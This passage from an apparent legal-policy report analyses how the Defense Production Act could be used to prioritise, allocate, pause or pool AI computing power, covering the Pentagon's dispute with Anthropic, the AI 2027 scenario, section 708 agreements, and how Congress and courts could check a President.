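| Priority access to an existing cloud service | Priority power | The company may not offer exactly what the government wants |
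| A set-aside of capacity for a defense program | Allocation power | Commerce has to explain why rated orders would not be enough |
| Chips for a public cloud | Title III purchases, with the priority power | Civilian uses of the cloud are hard to connect to defense |
| Transfer of computing power from several AI companies to one | Allocation power | The order picks a private winner |
| An order to stop a training run and leave the machines idle | Allocation power | Nobody receives the resource |
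| Seizure of chips or a data center | None in the current Act | Congress let the requisition power lapse |

### Priority access and set-asides

The government could most easily defend a rated order for computing time that a cloud company already rents to other customers. The government would not have to find that computing time is scarce, and the company would not have to change its product. Rozenshtein calls the power to issue rated orders the DPA's workhorse and considers it well established. A rated order to an AI developer would put the government's requests to a model ahead of everyone else's.

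The government's case gets weaker as its demands move further from what the company already sells. Secret military work might require a cluster cut off from outside networks, and a cloud company that rents accelerators over the internet may not have one. It may also never have offered a single customer 30,000 accelerators on one network. Under Commerce's rules, the company could reject an order for either as a request for a service it doesn't perform, unless Commerce directed otherwise.

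A set-aside ranks second because the allocation clause is broadly worded but has rarely been used in modern practice. Officials can also reserve capacity before they know exactly what they will buy, so a company can more easily argue that they have not identified a real need. A modest set-aside for a named program, spread across several companies, would probably survive a challenge, but one that reserved a third of a company's accelerators for "AI leadership" would be much harder to defend.

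### The threat against Anthropic

The only known threat to use Title I against an AI developer concerned a model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, it could lose its contract, and officials also threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the DPA. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued the company at $380 billion and warned of a massive legal fight.

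The Pentagon might have wanted the same model without the contractual limits, or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude not to resist certain uses.

Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon most likely wanted the contract changed. The government could argue that Claude would be the same product on different terms, since its weights and capabilities would not change. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the service and that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, who thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly toward the government, because the allocation clause lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate.

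Dodge was much more skeptical. He told AP that nobody had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe, and he expected the government to lose in court.

The clause is broad, as Rozenshtein says, but conditions have to attach to an allocation. The Pentagon already had access to Claude and was not competing with other customers for a limited supply. An order that changed only the contract's restrictions would look more like regulating Anthropic's terms than deciding who gets a service. The government could reply that section 101(a) does not require scarcity, so the outcome would be uncertain.

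Forced retraining would be harder to justify because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The government would start from a stronger position under the DPA, which explicitly allows compulsion, than the FBI did under the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts carry out their existing powers. But a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something so contrary to its design. Retraining would also raise free-speech claims that an order for computing time mostly would not.

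The law firm Jones Walker points out that forcing an AI company to remove its safety protections is an extraordinary form of technology regulation. Mehra's objection to Biden's reporting rules is therefore relevant here too. If the Act exists to secure supplies and not to regulate a technology, that limit applies whether a President wants more safety testing or fewer safety restrictions.

Anthropic refused the demand. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, though it would keep serving the military during a six-month transition. Anthropic said it would challenge any such designation in court. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat.

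The government issued no DPA order, so the dispute gave courts no chance to test either reading. Officials had suggested that Claude was important enough to justify compulsion, then labeled its maker, Anthropic, a supply chain risk. If they later tried to compel Anthropic under the Act, the company would certainly cite that designation against them.

Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need a winning legal case if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior. The threat did not work, although other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. A cloud company with many other government contracts might be more willing to compromise.

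### Products a company does not supply

The Anthropic dispute depended partly on the older question of whether the government can make a company accept an order for something it doesn't normally produce. The power to compel acceptance covers any company the President finds capable of the work, and the government can argue that this may include a company that has never sold the product. On this reading, the government could require a car company with suitable machinery to make tank parts.

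Baker found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security had taken this broad view. He was not convinced, because he thought Congress should say so clearly if it wanted companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply.

In the best-known modern example, President Trump directed the Secretary of Health and Human Services in March 2020 to make General Motors accept and prioritize orders for ventilators, which it did not normally produce. But GM was already preparing to build them with a medical device company, so the episode shows little about what a court would do if a company refused.

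Commerce's rules let a company reject such an order, but Commerce can override the refusal. For lasting protection, a company would therefore have to persuade a court that the Act itself does not cover new products.

This problem is smaller for computing power than for models. An hour on an Nvidia H200 is much the same whether a bank or the Navy rents it, and the chip needs no redesign for a new customer. If the company already rents out that kind of machine, the government can describe its order as an ordinary purchase.

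The government and cloud companies could still disagree over terms. A cloud contract might prohibit customers from using the machines to operate weapons, for example, and the Pentagon might demand the machines without that restriction. The government would have a better argument than it had against Anthropic, because a use restriction is easier to separate from a rented server than from a model trained to behave in a certain way.

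A President could also pressure a model developer through its computing supply. Anthropic rents nearly all its hardware, so Commerce could try to bar cloud companies from renting accelerators to developers that did not accept "any lawful use" of their models. The words "upon such conditions" give this some textual support. But the condition would have little to do with distributing accelerators, and a court could see it as an attempt to evade the limits on compelling a new product. The government would have a stronger case if it showed that a specific defense program needed both the accelerators and the unrestricted model.

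### Chips for a public cloud

Dodge's 2024 proposal for a public cloud, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, would mostly use government money. The President would buy GPUs under Title III and use the priority power to get them ahead of private customers. A federal agency would run the cloud, perhaps starting with the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation program that has given researchers access to AI tools through private cloud companies.

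Title III lets the President buy industrial resources and critical technology items "for Government use or resale". The President normally has to find that:

- the resource is essential to national defense,
- industry would not otherwise supply enough of it, and
- a Title III purchase is the most practical and cost-effective way to get it.

Dodge suggests that officials could cite GPU shortages and the vulnerability of private clouds to cyberattack. He also argues that AI could help locate and run renewable energy projects, which the Act's opening findings encourage.

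Congress must approve Title III actions that exceed $50 million. That amount would buy only about 1,700 H100 chips at $30,000 each, the highest price Dodge uses. But the President can waive the limit and the required findings during a national emergency, or after determining that a shortfall would severely impair national defense capability. Dodge notes that presidents often waive them. The Federal Register's *Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements* (2026) contains a February memorandum from President Trump to the Pentagon under the same section.

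Money is a greater obstacle. The DPA Fund, which pays for these purchases, may not exceed $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation. At $30,000 each, $750 million would buy 25,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of the world's AI compute in January 2026, and leave nothing for buildings, networking or electricity. Dodge recommends raising both dollar limits or exempting GPUs from them. Congress has raised the transaction limit for other goods, to $85 million for high-purity beryllium and $200 million for radiation-hardened electronics.

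A rated order to Nvidia for the 25,000 chips would not need the civilian-market finding, so the government has a better case than Dodge's account suggests. Dodge writes that the President would have to make the finding before using the priority power to get the chips. If that were true, the plan could fail, because such a small purchase would hardly cause widespread civilian hardship.

How well the Act supports the cloud depends on what the cloud is for. Dodge expects it to serve mainly government users at first, but hopes it could become a full public option that helps break the hold of dominant companies. A cloud for military researchers fits the Act well, but one that rents cheap computing time to start-ups serves competition policy, which is not part of the Act's definition of national defense. Renting out the chips also may not count as either "Government use" or "resale". A President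 would be safest building the cloud for defense agencies and asking Congress to authorize wider access.

### Moving computing power to one company

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, describes a far more drastic use of the Act. Its authors include the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is racing a Chinese company, DeepCent, to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

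In the story, by August 2027 the White House has a contingency plan to take data centers from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. In one of the two endings, the President carries out a version of the plan in November, using the DPA to effectively shut down the five leading competitors' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

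The 50% figure is based on the assumption that American companies hold about 70% of the world's AI compute, but that some of it is too scattered, too important to other users or too hard to secure. Such a transfer would be enormous. In January 2026, 30% of the world's AI compute was about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 was under 12% of that world total, and the combined use of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI was about 41%. To reach 50%, the government would have had to take all of that compute and more from other cloud customers.

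Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors do not assume that the Act would let a President do all this over the companies' objections. They write in their notes that resistance from the chief executives would make the plan a "huge political and legal nightmare". In the November version of the scenario, the executives agree not to sue and accept token payments for their companies' computing power. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure.

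The legal case for this demand depends mostly on the companies' consent. Without it, they could argue that Title I lets the government distribute the use of their machines but not force a permanent sale to a competitor. Token payments would further weaken the government's case, because it cannot use a rated order to make a company accept less than its normal price. The companies would also have property claims.

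A President would have to explain why one company needed all that computing power for defense. A new military model might justify moving some of it for several months. Showing that a defense program required ending five other companies' projects would be much harder, especially if those companies could also build models for the Pentagon. Commerce's rule on distributing allocation orders fairly among suppliers would also make such an order harder to justify. An order that moved 30% of the world's AI compute would probably control its general distribution, so the President would need to make the civilian-market finding.

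The case for favoring one company also depends on that company having a clear lead. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later variation on the scenario, observes that several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. The government would then have trouble explaining why national defense required choosing OpenBrain, and why a small lead justified the delay of moving everyone's work.

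*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses a single government-controlled project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It suggests that the DPA may make such a project possible because the President can compel companies to accept contracts and can control the distribution of materials. These powers could get the project many of its supplies, but neither lets the government take ownership of an AI company, dismiss its management, or run the company itself.

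Another objection is practical. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), the essayist jhallard raised the problem of tacit knowledge, which employees have but nobody has written down. A government that moved the machines might lose the people who knew how to use them. A commenter in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* offers a partial answer, that researchers from the other projects would probably join OpenBrain. That is plausible if they like the plan, but the government could not make them stay.

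A narrower transfer would have a much better chance in court. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a Defense Department contract with a DX rating, the highest priority. Under Commerce's rules, OpenBrain could put the same rating on orders for cloud capacity, but only for as much as it needed to perform that contract. It would pay the normal price, and the owners would keep their chips. A rival that had never rented out its machines could refuse, unless Commerce overrode the refusal. This would give OpenBrain a large advantage on military work but would not shut down its competitors.

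### Stopping a training run

A President could probably stop a commercial training run if a defense program needed the cluster. If Commerce interrupted a run so that electric utilities could use the cluster to search their software for flaws, it would be moving a resource from one user to another, which is what allocation normally means.

It is much less clear that Commerce could stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous, then leave the machines idle. The government would argue that withholding a resource can promote national defense. If officials had good evidence that a model could disable the power grid, they could point to the definition of national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The President may also allocate facilities "to such extent" as he thinks appropriate, and the government could say that this includes allocating none of a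 cluster to a dangerous project.

The developer would answer that allocating something means deciding who gets it, and here nobody would get it. Critics of Biden's reporting rules similarly argued that the Act "is about production… not restriction". Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, considered that argument legally dubious. But they were discussing a duty to report, which leaves a company free to continue its work. The argument is much stronger against an order that stops the work and supplies nothing to a defense program.

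An industry-wide pause would also require Commerce to restrict every large American cluster, because a developer that could not use one might rent another. That would probably amount to controlling the general distribution of accelerators, so the President would need to make the civilian-market finding. That finding depends on the government's own defense need for the accelerators, and the government would have no such need if it wanted nobody to use them. Even a well-supported finding that AI was dangerous would not meet the requirement that chips be scarce.

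Officials might try conditions instead of a ban. Commerce could, for example, let companies train models on large clusters only if the models passed safety tests. Bullock and colleagues thought it "reasonably likely" that the government would use Title I for some kind of licensing, whether for AI hardware or for creating or releasing models. They deliberately did not estimate the chance that such a rule would survive in court, and they concluded that existing laws could not support a complete licensing system. A testing condition would be easiest to defend if the cluster were already reserved for a defense project, since the government would have an obvious interest in whether the resulting model was safe to use.

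Outside the DPA, the President might also use Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the seizure or shutdown of electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues think this may include computers and servers, but they considered the government unlikely to use the power to oversee AI. On its face, Section 606(c) fits a shutdown better than Title I does, because the government would not have to argue that shutting down a computer counts as allocating it.

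New legislation would be clearer still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlined a law for leading AI developers that would let the government block risky training and would require risk assessments and outside testing. The proposal does not prove that the President lacks this power already, since a company may prefer a law with defined tests and limits to a vague emergency power. But such a law would let officials act on the danger directly, without having to present a safety decision as a way of managing supplies.

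### Seizing chips or a data center

Title II of the original Defense Production Act let the President requisition equipment, materials and facilities for national defense, after determining that the need was immediate and that the government had exhausted other ways of getting them on fair terms. The owner was entitled to just compensation. That power lapsed in 1953, and no part of the current Act replaces it.

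The government could argue that it no longer needs a requisition power because allocation can achieve nearly the same result. Commerce could direct a cloud company to devote an entire data center to the Pentagon and keep renewing the order. The company would still own the site but could not choose who used it. Losing the use of its AI chips this way might be almost as bad for the company as losing the chips themselves, since newer models would have made them much less valuable by the time the order ended.

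The history of Title II is a good reason to reject the broadest version of this argument. Title II covered both property and "the use thereof", so Congress recognized that the government could requisition a factory's use without becoming its owner. Congress also attached stricter conditions to requisitioning than to allocation. If the allocation clause had always allowed the President to take over a factory indefinitely, Congress would have had little reason to write those conditions.

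The same history does not rule out every order that controls how a company uses its property. Congress gave the President both powers in 1950, so the allocation power must cover some orders of this kind. A 90-day order that leaves the company's staff in charge and pays the normal price for computing time is still recognizably an allocation. The government would have a weaker case if it sent its own staff to run the building, removed the chips, or kept renewing the order after the original program had ended.

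An easier way for the government to own chips is to place a rated order with a manufacturer that sells them. Most cloud companies sell computing time, so they could reject a rated order for the accelerators in their data centers on the ground that they do not supply chips. The government would have reason to seize a cluster mainly if it needed a large one running within days, before Nvidia could deliver new machines. Even then, it could usually place a rated order for time on an existing cluster, with far less legal risk.

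### Voluntary agreements

Section 708 offers a way for companies to pool computing power by consent. Competitors who agree to share capacity or limit their output may violate antitrust law. Under section 708, the government can help them make a voluntary agreement and give them a defense against antitrust suits or prosecutions for carrying it out.

The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. An official must consult the Federal Trade Commission and get the Attorney General's approval before bringing the companies together. Before an agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose. Companies lose the protection if they use the agreement as cover for ordinary price fixing.

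President Trump used section 708 in a June 11, 2026, memorandum to the Pentagon (Federal Register, 2026). He found that limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks were constraining the munitions industry. He then gave the Defense Secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, the authority to arrange voluntary agreements.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the defense industrial base, said the agreements would let companies "essentially collude". He wanted to bring together the 10 to 12 companies interested in making solid rocket motors to discuss investment, shortages and certification. The memorandum's specific findings concern munitions, so the Pentagon would be wise to get a new presidential finding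 before using the memorandum to organize cloud companies.

With that finding, five cloud companies could agree to keep 3% of their accelerators ready for an attack on critical infrastructure. They could choose common software so that a utility could move its work from one company to another, and decide in advance which customers would lose capacity first. Because they know which machines are easy to free up, they could probably do this with less disruption than officials writing an allocation order would cause. Section 708 also gives companies a defense against some breach-of-contract claims, but only for actions they take to carry out the agreement during an emergency, so they would want contracts that let them interrupt customers for exercises.

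AI developers could use the same process to cooperate on safety. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may discourage them from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly be beneficial. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Lawfare suggests they may have excluded unreleased models because they feared regulatory scrutiny.

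A joint pause in development would carry more antitrust risk. It would be an agreement among competitors not to make or release products, and courts ordinarily hold agreements to restrict output illegal without considering their justification, according to Lawfare. A section 708 agreement could give the companies an antitrust defense if the pause served national defense, for example by giving utilities time to fix flaws that a new model could exploit. The agreement would also avoid the dispute over whether leaving machines idle counts as allocation, because the companies would be choosing to pause.

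Section 708 would suit the cooperative companies in *AI 2027* better than compulsion, at least for sharing their computing power. A permanent merger of their projects would be harder to approve, because the Attorney General would have to explain why a temporary pool was not enough. A voluntary agreement also binds only the companies that join it, so if one large developer refused to pause or contribute its machines, the government would have to rely on the powers in Title I.

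## What Congress must approve and how it can stop the President

A President could use Title I without asking Congress first. Section 101(a) lets the President act without a vote, advance notice to Congress or a waiting period, and the President makes the finding that section 101(b) sometimes requires. Congress wrote stricter rules into other parts of the same Act, so it probably left a vote out of Title I deliberately. Trump's two administrations did not seek a vote before issuing the 2020 export rule on protective equipment, the Sable pipeline order or the 2026 order on battery and tungsten scrap.

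### Steps that need Congress

Section 104 bars the government from using any part of the Act to control wages or prices unless Congress authorizes it by joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the President normally signs. Without such a resolution, Commerce could tell cloud companies to reserve accelerators for hospitals, but it could not cap the rental price at $2 an hour.

The government would have a stronger argument if it set a price only in a single order. For example, Commerce might let a company keep half of a cluster on condition that it rented the other half to university researchers below the market rate. Officials would call the discount a condition that section 101(a) allows, while the company would call it a price control. The company has the better argument, because section 104 limits how anyone may read the rest of the Act.

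Congress's role under Title III depends on how the government spends the money. For loans and loan guarantees that total more than $50 million, the President only has to notify the relevant committees. Purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies under section 303 that total more than $50 million need an act of Congress, unless the President waives the requirement.

Waivers have made that vote much less important. Trump used one in each of his April 2026 energy determinations, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would use Section 303 to buy $400 million of its preferred stock, eight times the threshold. Some members of Congress then asked for more information about the deal's legal basis.

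Funding is a firmer limit on Title III, because section 717 lets the President use Title III powers only to the extent that Congress has provided funds in advance. The Act sets no such condition for Title I, but the Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The Pentagon would therefore also need funds before it placed a rated order.

A set-aside requires no money from Congress until an agency rents the reserved machines. Congress's control over spending is therefore weakest when the government reserves a company's capacity without paying for it.

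### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

The Pentagon has been trying to get computing power the ordinary way, by asking Congress for money. Its request for fiscal year 2027 included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan called the AI Arsenal, which is probably the largest part of that request. The department now pays for scattered clusters of GPUs. Under the plan, it would build data centers at several sites, secure enough for highly classified work, and fill them with its own chips.

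At $30,000 per H100, $46 billion would buy about 1.5 million chips, or a tenth of the world's AI compute in January 2026. In practice it would buy far fewer, because the money also has to cover buildings and other equipment. The $46 billion request is about 60 times the $750 million ceiling on the DPA Fund.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the $46 billion in a separate $350 billion package, along with $23.6 billion for Title III purchases, mostly for weapons supply chains. The White House hoped Congress would pass the package through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated", and Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defense spending bill.

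Republicans then lost both chambers in the November elections. On December 5 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said the administration was not considering reconciliation for next year and would look for "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*. It is no longer obvious which bill would include the AI infrastructure request.

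The temporary spending law now in force bars the Defense Department from using its money to start projects that had no funding in fiscal year 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). That would stop the Pentagon from using these funds to begin the AI Arsenal or to pay for a rated order supplying a new AI program. Officials could still charge an order to an existing program or use money left from earlier laws.

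A President who failed to get the $46 billion might use the allocation power instead. This would give the Pentagon access to machines but would not make them cheap. Renting 100,000 accelerators for a year at $5.45 an hour each would cost about $4.8 billion, and Congress would have to provide the money.

### When the Act expires

Section 717, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, ends Titles I, III and VII on a fixed date, except for four permanent sections:

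- section 104, which restricts price controls,
- section 707, which protects companies that obey orders,
- section 708, on voluntary agreements, and
- section 721, on government review of foreign investment.

If the Act lapsed, the President would lose the priority and allocation powers and the power to demand information. Companies could still pool computing power under a voluntary agreement under section 708. But the Act's definition of national defense would expire with the rest of Title VII, so their lawyers might want Congress to restore the definition before relying on that section.

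Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A six-year renewal ran out on September 30, 2025, and the powers lapsed until November 12, when Trump signed a spending law that extended them to January 30, 2026. Congress then extended them again, to September 30, 2026.

Congress last extended the DPA with one sentence in a temporary spending law, which it attached to a bill about trade with Africa. The sentence changed the DPA's expiration date to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48. Trump signed it on September 2. Members were voting to keep the government open, so the margins are weak evidence of what Congress thinks of the DPA.

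Congress had not passed another extension by December 5. Negotiators were discussing a spending law that would last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that the White House suggested March 31 and some Democrats preferred February. The main dispute was over money for the war with Iran. A new spending law would renew the DPA only if Congress included a separate line to do so, as it did in September.

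Another short extension seems likely, but a lapse is possible. On December 3, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of a government shutdown by December 12 at 17.5%, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

### What a lapse would do to existing orders

According to PolicyRisk's summary of section 717, *Termination of Chapter* (2026), a lapse would not cancel contracts, payments or other obligations that the government had already made under the Act. If the Pentagon had used a rated order to rent 30,000 accelerators for 90 days from November 15, the cloud company would still owe it the machines until February 13. It is less clear that the Pentagon would keep its place ahead of other customers, because that priority comes from section 101, which would have expired.

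A set-aside would be harder to preserve after the Act lapsed. The government could argue that the company's duty to reserve machines is an obligation under the Act. But section 717 mentions obligations alongside contracts and guarantees, which people agree to, and a company does not agree to a set-aside. The company could probably rent the machines out again. If it kept turning customers away, it might lose the protection of section 707, because no valid order would require it to refuse them.

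If the powers lapsed, Section 706, in the U.S. Code (2023), would still allow lawsuits and prosecutions over a company's earlier disobedience.

If Congress renewed the Act late, it would also have to decide what happened to orders during the gap. The September spending law made its flood insurance extension retroactive in case the law passed late, but did not do the same for its DPA extension. Without a retroactive clause, the government would be wise to reissue any allocation order after a lapse.

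The Pentagon also has some older powers. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used other laws to keep military orders moving. One was section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which lets the President place compulsory orders for articles and materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. That law might help the Pentagon buy chips, but it does not mention services, so it would be a weak basis for an order to rent out computing time.

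### The House bill and a plain extension

Congress could change only the expiry date again, or it could change the powers as well. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April, would do both. The committee's chair, Arkansas Republican French Hill, also proposed an amendment to the annual defense policy bill that would only extend the DPA to 2031 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares the two proposals.

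| Subject | Plain extension | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a Title I order | President deems it "necessary or appropriate" | President deems it necessary |
| Control of a material's general civilian distribution | Finding of scarcity and hardship | Same finding, plus a declared emergency or disaster |
| Time limit on that control | None | One year, plus up to 180 days |
| Maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order | $10,000 | $100,000 |
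| Large section 303 purchases | Act of Congress above $50 million, unless the President waives it | Written notice above $100 million |
| Year-end ceiling on the DPA Fund | $750 million | $2 billion, unless an official waives it |
| Expiry | 2031 | 2031 |

Deleting "or appropriate" would be a modest change. Officials could no longer defend an allocation order just by calling it useful, and a company could argue that a set-aside was unnecessary if a rated order would have worked. But the test would still be whether the President "deems" an order necessary, so a judge would review his judgment rather than decide the question independently.

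The time limit would matter more, but it applies only when the government controls a material's general distribution in the civilian market. If Commerce began dividing the country's accelerators among hospitals, banks and AI developers on January 15, 2027, it would have to stop after a year unless the President personally reported to Congress that an extension was essential. Commerce could then continue until about July 13, 2028, without a vote in Congress.

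The bill also requires no waiting period before the President starts again, so a President might make a new finding about a newer type of chip and claim another year. Or he might describe the order as allocating services or data centers, since the limit, like the finding required now, mentions only materials. Congress could prevent this second approach by adding services and facilities to section 101(b).

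The bill has a less obvious disadvantage for AI companies. The text Congress published would let agencies waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up procurement of critical technologies under Title I. The bill takes its definition of those technologies from the foreign investment rules, which cover many export-controlled products and so probably include advanced AI chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define "relevant". Commerce might therefore claim it could waive its own rule against taking a disproportionate share from one supplier.

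Congress would also give up its vote on large section 303 purchases. The bill would no longer let the President waive the notice requirement, and committees would probably find guaranteed notice more useful than the vote, which presidents often avoided. Appropriations would still limit the spending.

Neither proposal will be easy to pass. H.R. 7688 had no Senate companion in August, and it will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3. The House passed its defense policy bill 216–212 in July, after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the Iran war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The defense policy bill was still pending in December. A plain extension is easier to attach to other legislation, but it would leave the President's powers over AI compute unchanged for five years.

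### How much the emergency condition would restrain a President

H.R. 7688 would let the President control the general civilian distribution of a material only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Because this condition is in section 101(b), the President could issue rated orders and most orders to a single cloud company without an emergency.

Even a market-wide order would face little obstacle. The President declares national emergencies himself under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which does not define the term. He might not need to declare a new one for AI compute, because President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015 and later presidents have renewed it. The government could cite that emergency to justify spreading accelerators among electric utilities so that they could find flaws in their software.

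The condition would still exclude some orders, because the powers would have to "address" the emergency. For example, a declaration about cyberattacks would not justify moving computing power to a company that only wanted to build a better chatbot than its Chinese competitors.

The condition would also give Congress a faster way to respond. Under the National Emergencies Act, the President must tell Congress about an emergency declaration and publish it. Members can then propose a joint resolution to end the emergency. Committees cannot delay the resolution indefinitely, and the Senate can pass it without the 60 votes it needs for most bills. If the resolution became law, an allocation that depended on that emergency would lose its legal basis. The DPA now has no comparable procedure for challenging an order.

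But the President can veto the resolution. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress could not override him. A President who had declared an emergency to allocate AI compute would very likely veto a resolution to end it.

Congress could restrain the President much more by making each market-wide order expire after, say, 60 days unless both chambers voted to continue it. The President would then need a majority in each chamber to keep the order, whereas under H.R. 7688 his opponents would usually need two-thirds of each to end it.

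### What Congress could do after an order

Current reporting would be too slow to help Congress stop a 90-day set-aside. A committee of agency heads reports to Congress each year on the use of Title I, and the order could easily end before the report arrived. H.R. 7688 would require agencies to list all their priority ratings and allocations each year, and would require an official to testify about the committee's report. The list would help Congress notice a pattern, though an allocation of AI compute could be one entry among about 300,000 rated orders. The bill's proposed online dashboard of DPA actions would be more useful than the annual list if officials updated it promptly.

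Hearings could begin within days. Democrats will lead the committees in both chambers from January 3, 2027, so they won't need Republican support to call witnesses or issue subpoenas. A committee could demand the plan that Commerce must write before an allocation, including its estimate of the harm to civilian customers. It could also ask cloud companies which customers had lost capacity. Commerce might resist a subpoena for months, but the companies would probably cooperate willingly. None of this would cancel the order, but it could embarrass the administration and give a company useful evidence.

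Congress has more power over money. It could forbid Commerce to spend funds on issuing or enforcing allocations of AI compute. Democrats are seeking a similar limit on the Iran war. Senator Tim Kaine was working on language to block money for offensive operations unless Congress authorized them, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The same kind of clause could block funds for allocating accelerators unless Congress voted to authorize the allocation.

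The President could veto this restriction only by vetoing the entire spending bill that contained it. That gives Congress leverage, but using it can lead to a shutdown. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, did not support using a shutdown as leverage. If Democrats hesitate to risk a shutdown over a war, they may be even less willing to risk one over cloud capacity.

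If a spending limit only cut off money for enforcing an order, a company would still have a legal duty to obey it, and the Justice Department might prosecute the company for disobeying once the limit expired. Congress should therefore also provide that the order has no effect while the limit lasts.

Repealing the allocation power, or canceling one order by law, would be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the President would probably veto such a bill. Overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats will control both chambers from January but would still need many Republicans to vote against a President of their own party.

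Congress would have its best chance to stop the President when the Act next came up for renewal. A majority in either chamber could block an extension, whereas overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both. If the next extension runs only to February or March, the new Democratic majorities will control the one after it. They could refuse to renew the Act unless the President accepted limits on allocating AI compute, such as a vote after 60 days.

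The threat to let the Act expire is only partly credible, because expiry would also end the priority power that the Pentagon uses for missiles, aircraft and other routine purchases, which many Democrats would not want. The President would also know that Congress has nearly always renewed the Act. But he would want the renewal too, and he could not get it by vetoing a bill.

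## When a court becomes involved

A President does not need a judge's permission to allocate computing power. Section 706, the Defense Production Act's provision on lawsuits, lets the government go to court when someone disobeys an order or is about to. Before that, only the government's own lawyers review the order's legality, and their review can be limited. In the opinion that preceded the Sable pipeline order, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) accepted the facts in the company's letter as true while acknowledging that it could not yet verify them. An AI developer that wanted a competitor's cluster could likewise supply the facts.

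### If the company refuses

Section 103 of the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to willfully disobey a Title I order. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. That fine alone would not deter a large cloud company, since $10,000 rents one of the newest accelerators for about 11 weeks at November 2026 prices. General federal sentencing law allows larger fines of up to $200,000 for a company convicted of a misdemeanor of this grade, or up to twice what the company gained or others lost. Executives would probably worry more about the risk of prison.

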